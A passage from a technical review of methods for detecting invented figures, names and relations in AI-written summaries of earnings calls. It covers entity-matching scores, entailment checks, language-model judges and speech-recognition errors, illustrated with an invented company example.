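The placeholder "compname" causes the same problem if the recogniser labels it as a name, since no manager says it. Other correct entities may be missing because the model rounded an amount or transcription software transcribed a name incorrectly. Rehman did not sort the missing entities by cause, so the share of hallucinations among them is unknown.

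The recogniser can distort the scores too. Rehman, Mandal and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucination Reduction in Long Input Text Summarization*, used the same scores on summaries of medical papers and found that the recogniser labelled many unimportant phrases as entities. Whether those phrases matched the reference still affected F1. Nan and colleagues checked ten short reference summaries of news by hand and found that the recogniser had identified and matched every entity correctly. That is a small sample, though, and those summaries contain few of the abbreviations found in Reuters's earnings bullets.

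A program can easily treat "Q2", "second quarter" and "2Q" as the same. Matching calendar dates to quarters is harder because companies' financial years differ. Gap's third quarter, for example, ends around the end of October, while Phillips 66's ends in September. The program needs each company's reporting calendar to work out which quarter a phrase such as "the October quarter" refers to.

Nan and colleagues avoided the problem by ignoring dates, times and numerals, since people write them in many ways. They counted only the names of people, organisations, places, events and similar entities. This would leave three of the six entities in the Northfield summary to check.

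### Matching part of a name

Nan and colleagues accept a match on any part of a name, so "Barack Obama" in a summary matches "Obama" in the source. They ignore capitalization and don't count matches on common function words such as "the". Rehman also accepts partial matches.

The rule is convenient for people's names but risky for company names. If a summary mentions General Motors and the transcript mentions only General Electric, the word "General" makes the names match. The rule would also match company names to ordinary words, such as "Target" to a manager's remark about a sales target, or "Gap" to a gap in the market.

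The rule is worse still for amounts and dates. "$96 million" has two parts, and the word "million" occurs in almost every earnings call. Applied literally to the seven lines of the Northfield example, the rule gives the wrong result every time:

| Line | Correct? | Part found in the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: cash flow of $96 million | No | "million" | Passes |
| B: adjusted EPS of $1.04 | No | "1.04" | Passes |
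| C: third-quarter forecast of $4.80 to $5.00 | No | "quarter", "4.80", "5.00" | Passes |
| D: revenue of $412.6 billion | No | "412.6" | Passes |
| E: revenue rose by $36 million | No | "million" | Passes |
| F: Brandt bought Halden | No | "Brandt", "Halden" | Passes |
| G: revenue of about $0.41 billion | Yes | None | Fails |

Even the simple number search catches lines A and E. Nan and colleagues left out amounts and dates, so they would not have had this problem. Rehman does not say whether the partial rule covered amounts and dates. If it did, the published entity precision gives too much credit for invented amounts.

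A second kind of accidental match affects the three hybrid models. They received at most 15 sentences of each call, but Rehman compared their summaries with all the prepared remarks. An amount that a model invented could therefore be counted as a match because a manager used the same amount in a passage the model never received.

### Aliases, tickers, subsidiaries and renamed companies

Requiring the whole name to match would reject General Motors in the example above, but it would also reject many correct names. Companies go by several:

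- **Short names and abbreviations.** A manager may say "JPMorgan" where the summary has "JPMorgan Chase".
- **Tickers.** A ticker is the code for a company's shares, and it may share no word with the name. Ford's is the single letter F.
- **Subsidiaries and brands.** Gap Inc. owns Old Navy and also a brand called Gap. A fall in sales at the Gap brand is not the same as a fall at the whole company, although a summary could use the word "Gap" for both.
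- **New names.** FleetCor renamed itself Corpay in 2024. A summary of its 2021 call that used the new name would be right, but a search of the transcript would not find it.

A better method gives each company one identifier and compares identifiers instead of words. The SEC already assigns a number to every company that files reports with it, and the number stays the same when the company changes its name. A developer would still have to collect each company's aliases and record when each was in use. Subsidiaries need their own identifiers, linked to the parent's, so that the program does not accept Old Navy's sales as Gap Inc.'s.

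Katwe and colleagues tried this on medical text, using a database that gives "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" the same identifier. In one example, a summary with correct synonyms had scored 0.27 for its entities, and a summary with invented conditions had scored 0.30. With the identifiers, the scores became 0.47 and 0.35, so the better summary scored higher. Across 50 medical articles, however, the average score rose by only 0.007. They did not test the method on company names.

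Identifiers would not catch the error in line F, "Brandt bought Halden", which names the wrong buyer but still has an entity precision of 100%. Nan and colleagues considered such errors much harder to find than invented names and did not try to measure them.

### Removing unsupported names from the training data

Nan and colleagues wanted to reduce invented names as well as count them. They suspected that models learned to invent names from the summaries they were trained on. In XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, only 79% of the names in the human-written summaries appeared in the articles. Each summary was originally the article's opening sentence, and the rest of the article did not always repeat the names in that sentence.

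Removing every training sentence that contained a name missing from its article cut the training set by about a third. With this filtering, a BART model's entity precision rose from 93.6% to 98.2%. A version that learned to list the important names before writing the summary reached 99.0%.

The benefit was less consistent on medical papers. Rehman and colleagues found that filtering raised LED's entity precision from 93.4% to 96.0%, counting each entity once. Adding the list of names reduced it to 92.2%, below the model's original score. They deleted all numerals from the papers, so the experiment did not test amounts.

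Filtering might also remove any figures in ECTSum's Reuters bullets that aren't in the call transcript. But a filter that required exact matches would discard correct bullets that use "q2" where the transcript has "second quarter".

### Choosing among several summaries: HERMAN

Other researchers tried to improve summaries after a model had written them. Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020), in *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, built a system called HERMAN that checks dates, percentages, sums of money and other quantities. It works as follows:

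1. Take a human-written summary of a news article and label its quantities as verified.
2. Make a false copy by replacing its quantities with others of the same type from the article, and label those as unverified.
3. Train a model on both versions to tell them apart.
4. Have a summarising model produce several candidate summaries of a new article, score each with the trained model and keep the one with the highest score.

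The false copies contain deliberate context mismatches, so HERMAN is trained to detect the kind of error that a number search misses. It told true and false versions apart about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The training labels were unreliable. Zhao and colleagues used XSum, in which 55% of the summaries contain a quantity. In the test set, fewer than 16% of summaries had a quantity that also appeared in the article. Many quantities labelled "verified" therefore had no visible support in the article, and the model may have learned to accept some invented ones.

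With BART's summaries, choosing the candidate that HERMAN scored highest raised ROUGE-1 precision, the share of a summary's words that are also in the reference, from 41.5% to 43.5%. Recall fell from 49.6% to 47.9%, and F1 rose from 44.6% to 44.8%. Choosing the shortest candidate gave higher precision (47.0%) and F1 (45.4%), but the shortest summaries contained fewer quantities.

Three people also compared the original and re-ranked summaries for 37 articles. They all agreed on 19, preferring the re-ranked summary for 12 and the original for seven. For the other 18, the majority votes were evenly divided between the two versions. The overall difference could easily be due to chance.

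In one case, HERMAN replaced a summary that mentioned "more than 1,500" cuts to savings rates with one that had the article's figure of "more than 1,000". In another, it chose a summary that wrongly gave a three-year-old girl's age as six. Re-ranking also can't correct an error that appears in every candidate, as it would if they all gave Northfield's adjusted EPS as $1.04, which is wrong.

### Replacing unsupported entities

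*Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that changes the summary itself. It looks for names and quantities in the summary that don't appear in the source, and replaces them with names or quantities of the same type that do, producing several versions. A model trained on true summaries and deliberately altered ones then picks the best version, which may be the original.

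The method changed 13.3% of a BART model's summaries of BBC articles. Two experts judged 95 of the changed summaries before and after the correction:

| Judgement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 23.8% | 59.5% |
| Content missing from the source | 71.7% | 9.2% |
| Content from the source, used wrongly | 1.7% | 29.1% |

More than twice as many summaries were faithful after the correction, but it also created many context mismatches. One summary gave Helmut Kohl's age at death as 87, which was true but not in the article. The program could only replace it with another number from the article, and used 39.

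This side effect is a serious drawback for earnings summaries. In line A of the Northfield example, the program might replace the invented cash flow of $96 million with $382.0 million, the previous year's revenue. The line would still be wrong, but searching the transcript for the number would no longer reveal the error. When the source has no figure for a measure, deleting the statement is safer than replacing its number.

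### Adding relations between entities: the Composite Hallucination Index

The Composite Hallucination Index, which Katwe and colleagues published in September 2026, scores relations as well as names and quantities. Software breaks each sentence into a subject, a verb and an object, such as "Brandt", "bought" and "Halden", and looks for a similar combination in the source and the reference. The index combines the three scores using a harmonic mean, an average that stays low if any score is low.

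Line F needs this kind of check, but the transcript makes it difficult. Northfield's manager said "We bought Halden from Brandt". Because the subject is "we", neither "Brandt bought Halden" nor the correct "Northfield bought Halden" matches the source exactly. To tell them apart, the program has to identify "we" as Northfield. Managers say "we" constantly on earnings calls, and Katwe and colleagues acknowledge that their software sometimes fails to connect expressions for the same entity.

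Their "financial" collection consists of 200 CNN and Daily Mail news articles that a filter classed as financial, and they did not test the index on earnings calls or company filings. Quantities accounted for 39% of the errors in this collection, relations for 36% and names for 25%. Some of the summaries came from small, older models, and one set contained errors that the researchers had planted, so these shares may not apply to current models.

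The study compared the index with human ratings of summaries of general news rather than earnings calls. Across 16 summarising systems, the index had a correlation of 0.66 with the average of four ratings (consistency, fluency, coherence and relevance). Its correlation with consistency, the rating closest to faithfulness, was 0.25. The relation score alone had a correlation of 0.51 with consistency, so adding names and quantities made the index a worse guide to faithfulness.

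For individual summaries, the index correlated with the consistency ratings about as weakly as its quantity score alone. An entailment model called MiniCheck did better, with a correlation of 0.38, so a bank that wanted to flag individual doubtful summaries would do better to use MiniCheck.

The published formulas also need correcting, because they can't give a name or quantity score above 0.64, even for a perfect summary. The paper's examples include scores of 0.92 and 0.95, so those scores must come from a different calculation.

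*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models Using Entity Hallucination Index for Text Summarization* (2026) trained a model with the name score as its reward, and the model became more faithful about names in summaries of meeting transcripts. Meetings are closer to earnings calls than news articles are, but rewarding a model for using the right names does not teach it which company was the buyer.

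## Using a language model to find the wrong figure

Searching for numbers and names doesn't catch the errors in lines B, C and F of the Northfield example, because every number and name in those lines appears in the transcript. To catch them, a program has to consider what the sentences mean. It can use an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another. It can also give a general language model the transcript and the summary and ask which statements are wrong.

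Both methods can find errors that a search misses, but in tests on financial documents, many language models also flagged correct material, and some flagged all of it. Most of these tests used company filings and similar documents rather than earnings calls, and researchers had planted most of the errors.

### Entailment models, one sentence at a time

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and gives the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. To check a summary, a program takes the premise from the source and the hypothesis from the summary.

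Early attempts used the whole document as the premise, and one of them was right only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, blamed a mismatch in length, because entailment models learn mostly from pairs of single sentences. Their method therefore works on sentences:

1. Split the source and the summary into sentences.
2. Pair each summary sentence with every source sentence, and have the model estimate the probability of entailment for each pair.
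3. Keep the highest probability for each summary sentence.
4. Average these to get a score for the summary.

In their example, the three sentences of a summary had best scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, averaging 0.67. The third sentence had no support in the source. When the same model received both full texts at once, it gave the summary a probability of 0.91 and missed the error.

The lowest sentence score is better than the average for finding a wrong figure. If nine sentences score 0.98 and a tenth scores 0.04, the average is still 0.89.

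A second version of the method learns to combine all the scores for a sentence instead of keeping only the highest. Its balanced accuracy was 74.4% on six collections of news summaries, five percentage points higher than earlier methods. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful summaries, so guessing would score 50%.

The table shows the answers that a good entailment model should give for the three Northfield lines. They are not test results.

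| Summary line | Closest sentence in the transcript | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| B: Adjusted EPS was $1.04. | "Diluted EPS was $1.04, and adjusted diluted EPS was $1.21." | Contradiction |
| C: Northfield expects third-quarter adjusted EPS of $4.80 to $5.00. | "We expect full-year adjusted EPS of $4.80 to $5.00." | No entailment |
| F: Brandt bought Halden. | "We bought Halden from Brandt." | Contradiction |

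Line F is easier to check with this method than with one that compares subjects, verbs and objects. The model can reject the line without identifying who "we" are, because a company that sold Halden can't have been the buyer. Accepting the correct version, "Northfield bought Halden", does require identifying "we".

Splitting a call into sentences can cause false alarms. For example, FleetCor gave its EPS range and the period it covered in separate sentences, so neither sentence alone supports a correct summary of the forecast. A developer could reduce the problem by adding the company's name and the preceding sentences to each premise.

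### Judging claims with a general language model

A language-model judge can take the whole transcript as input, so it can connect "we" with Northfield and a range with the period mentioned earlier. It can also give a reason for each verdict. For line B, it could usefully explain that $1.04 is the GAAP figure and $1.21 the adjusted one, which an editor could confirm in seconds.

The main test of such a judge on financial text is by Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*. They used PHANTOM, a collection of questions and answers about company filings. PHANTOM's developers made its examples as follows:

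1. Take a passage of about 500 tokens from an annual report, a current report, a fund prospectus or a proxy statement (the document sent to shareholders before a vote).
2. Have Llama 3.3 70B write a question about the passage, with a faithful answer and a hallucinated one. Human experts checked some of these.
3. Surround the passage with other text from real filings, up to a total of 2,000 to 30,000 tokens. Place the passage at the beginning, middle or end.

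The longest of these texts are longer than an average call transcript. But they are written documents, and each answer deals with one question, while a summary covers a whole call.

PHANTOM's original hallucinated answers are usually longer than its faithful ones, which makes detection look easier than it is. Chen and colleagues compared 15,443 pairs and found that the hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35. No hallucinated answer had fewer than 28 words, while at least half of the faithful ones had 25 or fewer. A program that flagged every answer of 28 words or more would be right at least 75% of the time without reading the filing.

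The original errors also lack variety, since 81% of them are of one kind, misrepresentation of the source. Chen and colleagues therefore had a model write new wrong answers to 454 of the questions, aiming for nine kinds of error. A separate check found that 3,654 of the 4,085 usable answers were wrong and the other 431 were faithful to the source.

### Detection by type of error and length of text

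The table shows how many of the confirmed errors the first version of the judge flagged.

| Kind of error | Errors | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory | 452 | 94.7% |
| Numerical | 400 | 93.2% |
| Temporal | 441 | 88.9% |
| Entity | 357 | 82.4% |
| Reasoning hallucination | 453 | 76.4% |
| Unsupported inference | 454 | 73.6% |
| Instruction drift | 396 | 71.5% |
| Reasoning error | 400 | 61.8% |
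| PHANTOM's original style | 301 | 53.2% |

The judge did well on wrong numbers, periods and names, the errors that matter most in an earnings summary, even though many of these answers differed from the correct one by a single figure or name. It did worse on answers that differed more, which might seem easier to spot. None of the nine kinds of error corresponds to an EPS figure on the wrong accounting basis, so the results don't show how often the judge would catch line B.

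The length of the text made no clear difference to how often the judge missed errors. When Chen and colleagues sorted the errors into four groups by text length, the judge missed between 19% and 24% in each, whereas PHANTOM found that detection got worse as texts grew longer. The question seems to have mattered more, since the judge caught every error for 80 of the 454 questions and missed every error for four.

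The judge's overall accuracy was 80.2%. A program that flagged every answer would have scored 89%, because 89% of the answers were wrong. The judge's strength, which overall accuracy doesn't show, was that it rarely raised false alarms. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged only about 12 of the 431 faithful answers, or 3%.

### The two-stage detector

Chen and colleagues then rewrote the prompt so that the model first checks whether the answer is hallucinated and, if it is, chooses one of eight kinds of error. Accuracy rose from 80.2% to 95.6%, and the share of errors given the right label rose from 44.7% to 56.1%.

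The improvement may not carry over to summaries of new calls, because the new prompt also supplies the correct answer, which no one has when a model first summarises a call. Comparing two short answers is much easier than looking for evidence in a long filing.

The figures for each kind of error also don't establish how much the new prompt helped. One table in the paper gives the first judge's accuracy on temporal errors as 100%, but another implies that it missed 11% of them.

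The labels could save an editor time, but they are often wrong. The new detector labelled 610 answers as numerical errors, and only 345 of those labels were correct. The entity label was more reliable, with 278 of 307 correct.

### False alarms on correct financial statements

The PHANTOM study has so few faithful answers that it is a weak test of false alarms. *FinVerBench*, from May 2026, has a larger share of error-free material. It uses simplified annual financial statements from 43 large US companies. Each faulty version contains one planted error, usually a value changed by 0.5% to 20%. The models had to decide whether the figures in the statements were consistent with each other, without a source document.

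| Model | Errors found (62 faulty cases) | False alarms (43 correct cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

The seven models in the last row flagged every case, so their perfect detection rate does not show that they can detect errors. A newer model was not necessarily a better judge. Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms, but its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was among the seven. A company that uses a model as a judge would need to repeat the test each time it changes models.

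Bad arithmetic caused only a minority of the false alarms. In 39 of GPT-4.1's 41, the model had found a real but harmless difference between figures. For example, it added Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and flagged the mismatch with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The remaining $16.8 billion consisted of assets that the simplified statement didn't list. The prompt probably contributed, because it instructed the models to check such totals but didn't mention that some items might be missing.

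A judge is prone to the same mistake with summaries, because they leave out far more than these statements do. If a summary gives the revenue of two divisions out of three, the judge may report an error because the figures don't add up to the company's total. The judge's prompt should therefore explain that an omission is not a numerical error.

Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score was also partly due to how the errors were planted. Changing $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, which stands out among whole millions. When the planted values were rounded like the rest, the model found 79% of the errors, again with no false alarms. Since there were only 43 correct cases, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 8%.

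### Finding errors in longer documents

In August 2026, He, Gu and colleagues set a harder task in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* Their collection, FinED-Bench, contains 973 mostly Chinese documents, such as research reports, contracts and prospectuses, with 4,123 errors of 15 kinds. GPT-4o inserted the errors, and five financial experts removed unsuitable ones. An answer counted as correct only if the model quoted the faulty sentence and named the right kind of error.

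The table gives the results for two models on the errors most relevant to earnings summaries. "Found" is the share of planted errors that the model identified, and "right" is the share of its flags that were correct.

| Kind of error | GPT-4o: found | GPT-4o: right | Qwen3-14B: found | Qwen3-14B: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 90.0% | 73.9% | 61.6% | 78.7% |
| Conflicting dates | 80.0% | 38.9% | 33.5% | 73.9% |
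| Misused financial term | 66.7% | 60.0% | 18.3% | 69.2% |
| Different values for one quantity | 60.0% | 9.5% | 23.2% | 17.6% |
| Wrong calculation | 22.2% | 6.3% | 12.6% | 42.9% |
| All 15 kinds | 67.1% | 37.8% | 37.5% | 50.8% |

Wrong units, like the "billion" in line D, were the easiest of these errors for both models to find. Wrong calculations, like the one in line E, were the hardest, which is another reason to check them with ordinary code.

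GPT-4o found more errors than Qwen3-14B, but more than 60% of its flags were incorrect. For example, it flagged 2025 as an impossible date in a sentence about a company's first-quarter report for that year. The model may have treated 2025 as the future because its training data ended earlier. Earnings calls cover recent periods, so a judge's prompt should include the date of the call.

Two finance undergraduates who checked 100 of the documents also missed many errors. They found 44% to 61% of them, depending on the category, but about 84% of their flags were right. GPT-4o may have had an unfair advantage over them because it had inserted the errors itself.

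He and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on 56 English documents with 198 errors. It found half of the errors, and 57% of the errors it flagged were real.

The best F1 score fell from about 60% on short industry reports to 17% on company bylaws of about 50,000 words. The types of document differ in more than length, so length may not explain the whole decline. The contrast with PHANTOM still makes sense, because a judge given one answer only has to look for evidence about that answer, while a reviewer of a whole document has to check every sentence. Checking a summary is closer to the PHANTOM task, as long as the judge checks one claim at a time.

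### Planted and natural errors

The PHANTOM study, *FinVerBench* and the main test on FinED-Bench scored the models only on planted errors. He and colleagues don't say where the errors in their English documents came from. They collected 187 natural errors from 50 real documents, but used them only to check whether the planted errors had a similar mix of types. Errors that require reasoning made up 18% of the natural errors and 27% of the planted ones.

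Models had made the errors in Laban and colleagues' news summaries by accident, and people then labelled the summaries as faithful or unfaithful.

Planting errors lets the researchers count exactly how many a model misses, because they know where each one is. With natural errors, they can count only the missed errors that human readers noticed.

But a planted error can be recognizable by its form, as with the stray decimals and PHANTOM's long answers. A detector that has learned such clues would do worse on a real summary, where a wrong EPS figure has the usual two decimals and appears in a sentence of ordinary length.

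Tests with planted errors also have a far higher error rate than real summaries. In the PHANTOM study, 89% of the answers were wrong, and in *FinVerBench*, 59% of the cases were. Cao and colleagues found that about 5% of the numbers in summaries of annual reports were wrong. At that rate, a judge that catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct figures would raise about two false alarms for every error it caught.

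### Two verdicts from the same model

The bank researchers who tested summaries full of similar names also used a language model as a judge. Pawar and colleagues (September 2026) had GPT-4.1 compare each summary with its source and list every hallucinated claim, with its type and an explanation. The prompt defines ten categories:

- **Entity swap:** a fact attributed to the wrong entity, as in line F.
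- **Numerical error:** an incorrect number, percentage or date.
- **Negation flip:** a lost or reversed "not".
- **Temporal confusion:** events in the wrong order or period, as in line C.
- **Causal fabrication:** an invented cause.
- **Unsupported inference:** a conclusion that goes beyond the text.
- **Detail fabrication:** an invented detail, as in line A.
- **Merging claims:** two statements combined into a false one.
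- **Omission of qualifiers:** a tentative claim presented as definite.
- **Over-generalisation:** a narrow claim made broad.

There is no category for the wrong accounting basis, so a judge would probably put line B under numerical error.

The errors in these summaries arose naturally, although the source passages were designed to provoke them. Another language model wrote the passages and listed the key facts in each, and the judge received these lists too. A real call comes with no such list. Pawar and colleagues treated the judge's verdicts as the right answers when they tested other methods, so those tests can't reveal the judge's mistakes.

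GPT-4.1 judged each summary twice, and a summary counted as hallucinated if it was judged so either time. The second judgment helps less if it tends to repeat the first one's mistakes. Suppose each judgment catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct figures. If the two are independent, both miss an error 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so together they catch 91%. Both accept a correct figure 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so the false-alarm rate rises to 19%.

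The table applies these rates to 2,000 figures, of which 100 (5%) are wrong. In the third row, the second verdict repeats the first in half of the cases and is independent in the rest.

| Judges | Errors caught | False-alarm rate | Wrong figures caught (of 100) | Correct figures flagged (of 1,900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 10% | 70 | 190 |
| Two, independent | 91% | 19% | 91 | 361 |
| Two, partly repeating | 80.5% | 14.5% | about 81 | about 276 |
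| Two, identical | 70% | 10% | 70 | 190 |

Even if the two judges were fully independent, adding the second would catch 21 more wrong figures but also flag 171 more correct ones. Requiring both judges to flag a figure would catch fewer wrong figures, 49, but flag only 19 correct ones.

Two runs of GPT-4.1 with the same prompt and source are not independent, because they differ only through the random choice of words. If the model misreads "diluted" as "adjusted" in one run, it will probably do so in the next. A second run helps mainly with borderline cases, where the verdict can change from run to run by chance.

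The PHANTOM results support this. The judge missed about 22% of the wrong answers, and each question had about eight of them. If the misses had been independent, the judge would almost never have missed every wrong answer to a question, yet it did so for four questions. Something about those questions or filings made all their wrong answers hard to detect.

Using two different models should help, but they may still make the same mistakes. In *FinVerBench*, seven models from four companies flagged all 105 cases, so combining any of them would have added nothing.

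### A single rating for a whole report

Some researchers ask the judge for an overall rating instead of a list of errors. In *FinDebate*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2025) had several language models write investment reports from earnings calls. GPT-4o then scored 15 reports per system from 1 to 4 on each of eight qualities, including readability, coherence and factual accuracy.

This is the only one of these tests that uses earnings calls, but its scale is too coarse to find a wrong figure. For factual accuracy, a 4 means every number and remark matches the source, a 3 allows "only minor approximations", and a 2 means several errors. A long report with one serious error, such as $1.04 for adjusted EPS, fits none of these descriptions.

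The paper's definition of factual accuracy requires agreement with official transcripts and filings, but the prompt mentions only the call. A report that repeated a manager's slip of the tongue would therefore be accurate under the prompt but not under the definition.

Cai and colleagues published only the overall scores, so the accuracy scores are unknown. With Claude Sonnet 4, their full system scored 3.64, compared with 3.03 when the model wrote the report alone. If all eight qualities count equally, a one-point fall in accuracy lowers the overall score by only 0.125. A system could gain 0.6 points through better structure and fuller coverage while getting more figures wrong.

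A judge that checks each claim separately, like the one at BNY, shows an editor which claim to correct. It can flag the $1.04 and quote the sentence with the $1.21, without flagging the rest of the report.

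## When the transcript has the wrong number or name

Most of the checks described so far rely on the transcript being correct. If the transcript contains a wrong figure or name, a summary can match it and still be wrong. This can happen because speech recognition software misheard a manager or because the manager said the wrong figure. Comparing the summary with the transcript can't reveal either mistake.

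*RECOVER* (Kumar and Sachdeva, 2026) tested five current speech recognisers on recorded earnings calls. Their error rates were 9% to 15% for all words and 14% to 23% for words in names. The study did not measure amounts separately, so it doesn't show how often a transcript contains a wrong figure.

### From "fifteen" to "fifty"

OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, sometimes writes "sixty" when a speaker says "sixteen", according to an error analysis in *Digits micro-model for accurate and secure transactions* (2024). "Fifteen" and "fifty" are just as easy to confuse. In this invented example, Northfield's CFO announces a dividend.

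| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| CFO's words | "The board declared a quarterly dividend of fifteen cents a share." |
| Recogniser's words | "The board declared a quarterly dividend of fifty cents a share." |
| Published transcript | "The board declared a quarterly dividend of $0.50 a share." |
| Summary | Northfield declared a quarterly dividend of $0.50 a share. |

The summary's only number also appears in the transcript, so its number precision is 100%. An entailment model or a language-model judge should accept the line too. If the summary had given the correct figure, $0.15, a number search would have wrongly flagged it and number precision would have been zero.

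A reader might not notice anything odd either, because a company that earns $1.04 a share in a quarter can afford to pay out $0.50.

### When the speaker says the wrong figure

Now suppose the CFO said "fifty" by mistake. The transcript and summary would be the same as before, but the recogniser would have made no error. Listening to the recording again would reveal a mishearing, but it wouldn't reveal this mistake, because the CFO did say "fifty".

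Speakers often correct a slip at once, and the transcript then contains both figures. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) includes a line in which a caller says eighteen thousand, then "no", then eighteen thousand five hundred. A check that only searches the transcript for the summary's figure would accept either amount. A language-model judge is more likely to choose the right one because it can take the "no" into account.

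A correction can also come much later in the call, or not at all. If the CFO gives the wrong dividend in the prepared remarks and corrects it in the Q&A, a summary of the remarks alone will have the wrong figure.

### Measuring recognition errors

The standard measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate. Researchers compare its transcript with a reference, usually one that people made from the recording, and count the differences:

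> word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) ÷ words in the reference

The CFO's sentence has 11 words and the recogniser replaced one, so its word error rate is 1/11, or 9.1%. In a call of 8,600 words, the same wrong dividend would add only about 0.01 percentage points to the rate, the same as a missing "um".

Names also have little effect on the overall error rate. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested speech recognisers on English dictation in which 183 of 10,776 words were names. Every system got names wrong more often than other words. The largest gap was 9.7 percentage points, but it raised that system's overall error rate by only about 0.2 points.

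### Earnings-21 and Earnings-22

*Earnings-21* (2021) is a collection of recordings and transcripts of 44 earnings calls, made to test speech recognition on difficult material. The calls come from nine sectors and total about 39 hours, and the transcripts have labels for 25 kinds of entity. Microsoft's recogniser had the lowest error rate of the commercial systems tested in 2021. *Why Aren't We NER Yet?* (Szymański, Augustyniak and colleagues, 2023) cites its error rates as 15.8% for all words and 20.0% for words in entities.

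The kinds of entity differed widely. Szymański and colleagues report that dates, times and ordinal numbers such as "second" had lower error rates than proper names. For people, organisations and facilities, the rates were 30% to 50%. These scores are now history, but the mishearings behind them show what can happen to a name or figure:

| Spoken on the call | Microsoft's transcript |
|---|---|
| "one twenty eight total net" | "waterman twenty eight dot net" |
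| "see nexstar's annual report" | "sing next cars annual report" |
| "shuang liu and chief financial officer" | "strong will and chief financial officer" |
| "we have dominic macklon" | "we have dominic macklin" |

Misspelling Macklon is fairly harmless. But a summary that copied 28 from the first line, where the correct figure is 128, would pass a number search. A summary that correctly mentioned Nexstar, a media company, would fail a name search.

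Mishearings also cause errors in entity recognisers, the software that labels names and amounts for an entity check. Szymański and colleagues ran one on the Microsoft transcripts. They found that 37% of the results were partly or completely wrong even when the transcript had the right words. When a word inside an entity was wrong, the software labelled only 18% of such entities correctly.

The successor collection, *Earnings-22* (Del Rio, Ha and colleagues, 2022), covers a wider range of accents. It contains 125 English-language calls, totalling 119 hours, by companies from 27 countries. The researchers tested recognisers from four providers, including their own employer, Rev.com. Error rates were highest for two groups of companies, those from Asia and those from France, Italy and Greece. The researchers inferred accents from where each company had its headquarters, so some speakers are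 probably in the wrong group.

Many of the errors in those two groups were in common words. "Quarters" was among the hardest words on the Asian calls, as were "euro" and "grew" on the French, Italian and Greek ones. Errors in such words can change the period, currency or direction of a result without changing any digits.

### Current recognisers on the same calls

Kumar and Sachdeva split the Earnings-21 recordings into clips of about a minute and calculated separate error rates for the names of people, organisations and products.

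| Speech recogniser | All words | Words in names |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Transcribe | 9.1% | 23.0% |
| Speechmatics | 10.1% | 16.5% |
| AssemblyAI | 11.7% | 13.7% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 12.3% | 15.9% |
| Deepgram | 14.7% | 13.9% |

Amazon's AWS Transcribe had the lowest overall error rate but the highest error rate on names. Names make up only 1.75% of the words in the collection, so even if Whisper got every name right, its overall error rate would fall by only about 0.3 percentage points.

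Earnings-22 appears harder to transcribe than Earnings-21. In *FinAudio*, Cao and colleagues measured Whisper's error rate at 11.9% on Earnings-21 and 15.9% on Earnings-22. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general model that accepts audio, had rates of 19.2% and 28.1%. It dates from early 2025, so its scores are a poor guide to current general models.

Other recognisers have since overtaken Whisper. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares systems on four collections of long recordings, including both sets of earnings calls. As of March 2026, ElevenLabs Scribe v2 had the lowest average error rate, 7.3%, compared with 11.2% for Whisper-large-v3. The average includes interviews and TED talks, so the rate on earnings calls alone may be higher or lower.

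The most recent recordings are in Bloomberg's *Earnings25* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which contains 498 hours of calls that S&P 500 companies held in the fourth quarter of 2025. Parakeet, an open model from NVIDIA, had an error rate of 10.8% when capitalisation and punctuation differences counted as errors. The rate fell to 6.1% when the researchers ignored those differences and standardised the format of numbers and similar expressions in both texts. Because scoring rules affect the results this much, error rates from different studies are not directly comparable.

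By the stricter count, Parakeet's rate was about 15% on a few biotech and pharmaceutical calls, which use many technical terms. Jiang and colleagues give no separate rates for amounts, percentages or names.

### Turning spoken numbers into digits

A manager may say "three dollars and fourteen cents" (an example from *FuseAlign*, 2026), but readers expect "$3.14". Converting the words to digits can introduce an error even if the recogniser transcribed every word correctly. If Northfield's CFO gives adjusted EPS as "one twenty-one", the software could write $1.21 or $121.

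*The Hidden Cost of Digits* (Kacprzak and Fraś, 2026) describes similar mistakes by a conversion tool that OpenAI published with Whisper. The tool turns "twelve twenty-five" into 1225, even when the speaker means a time. It also turns the list "One hundred, two, one, one" into the single number 10211, because it removes the commas before converting the words.

Researchers use this tool only to score transcripts, so these mistakes distort the error rates. For example, a transcript that correctly gives the time as "12:25" gets an error rate of 66%. But the transcription software behind an earnings summary has to resolve the same ambiguities, and its mistakes would reach the reader.

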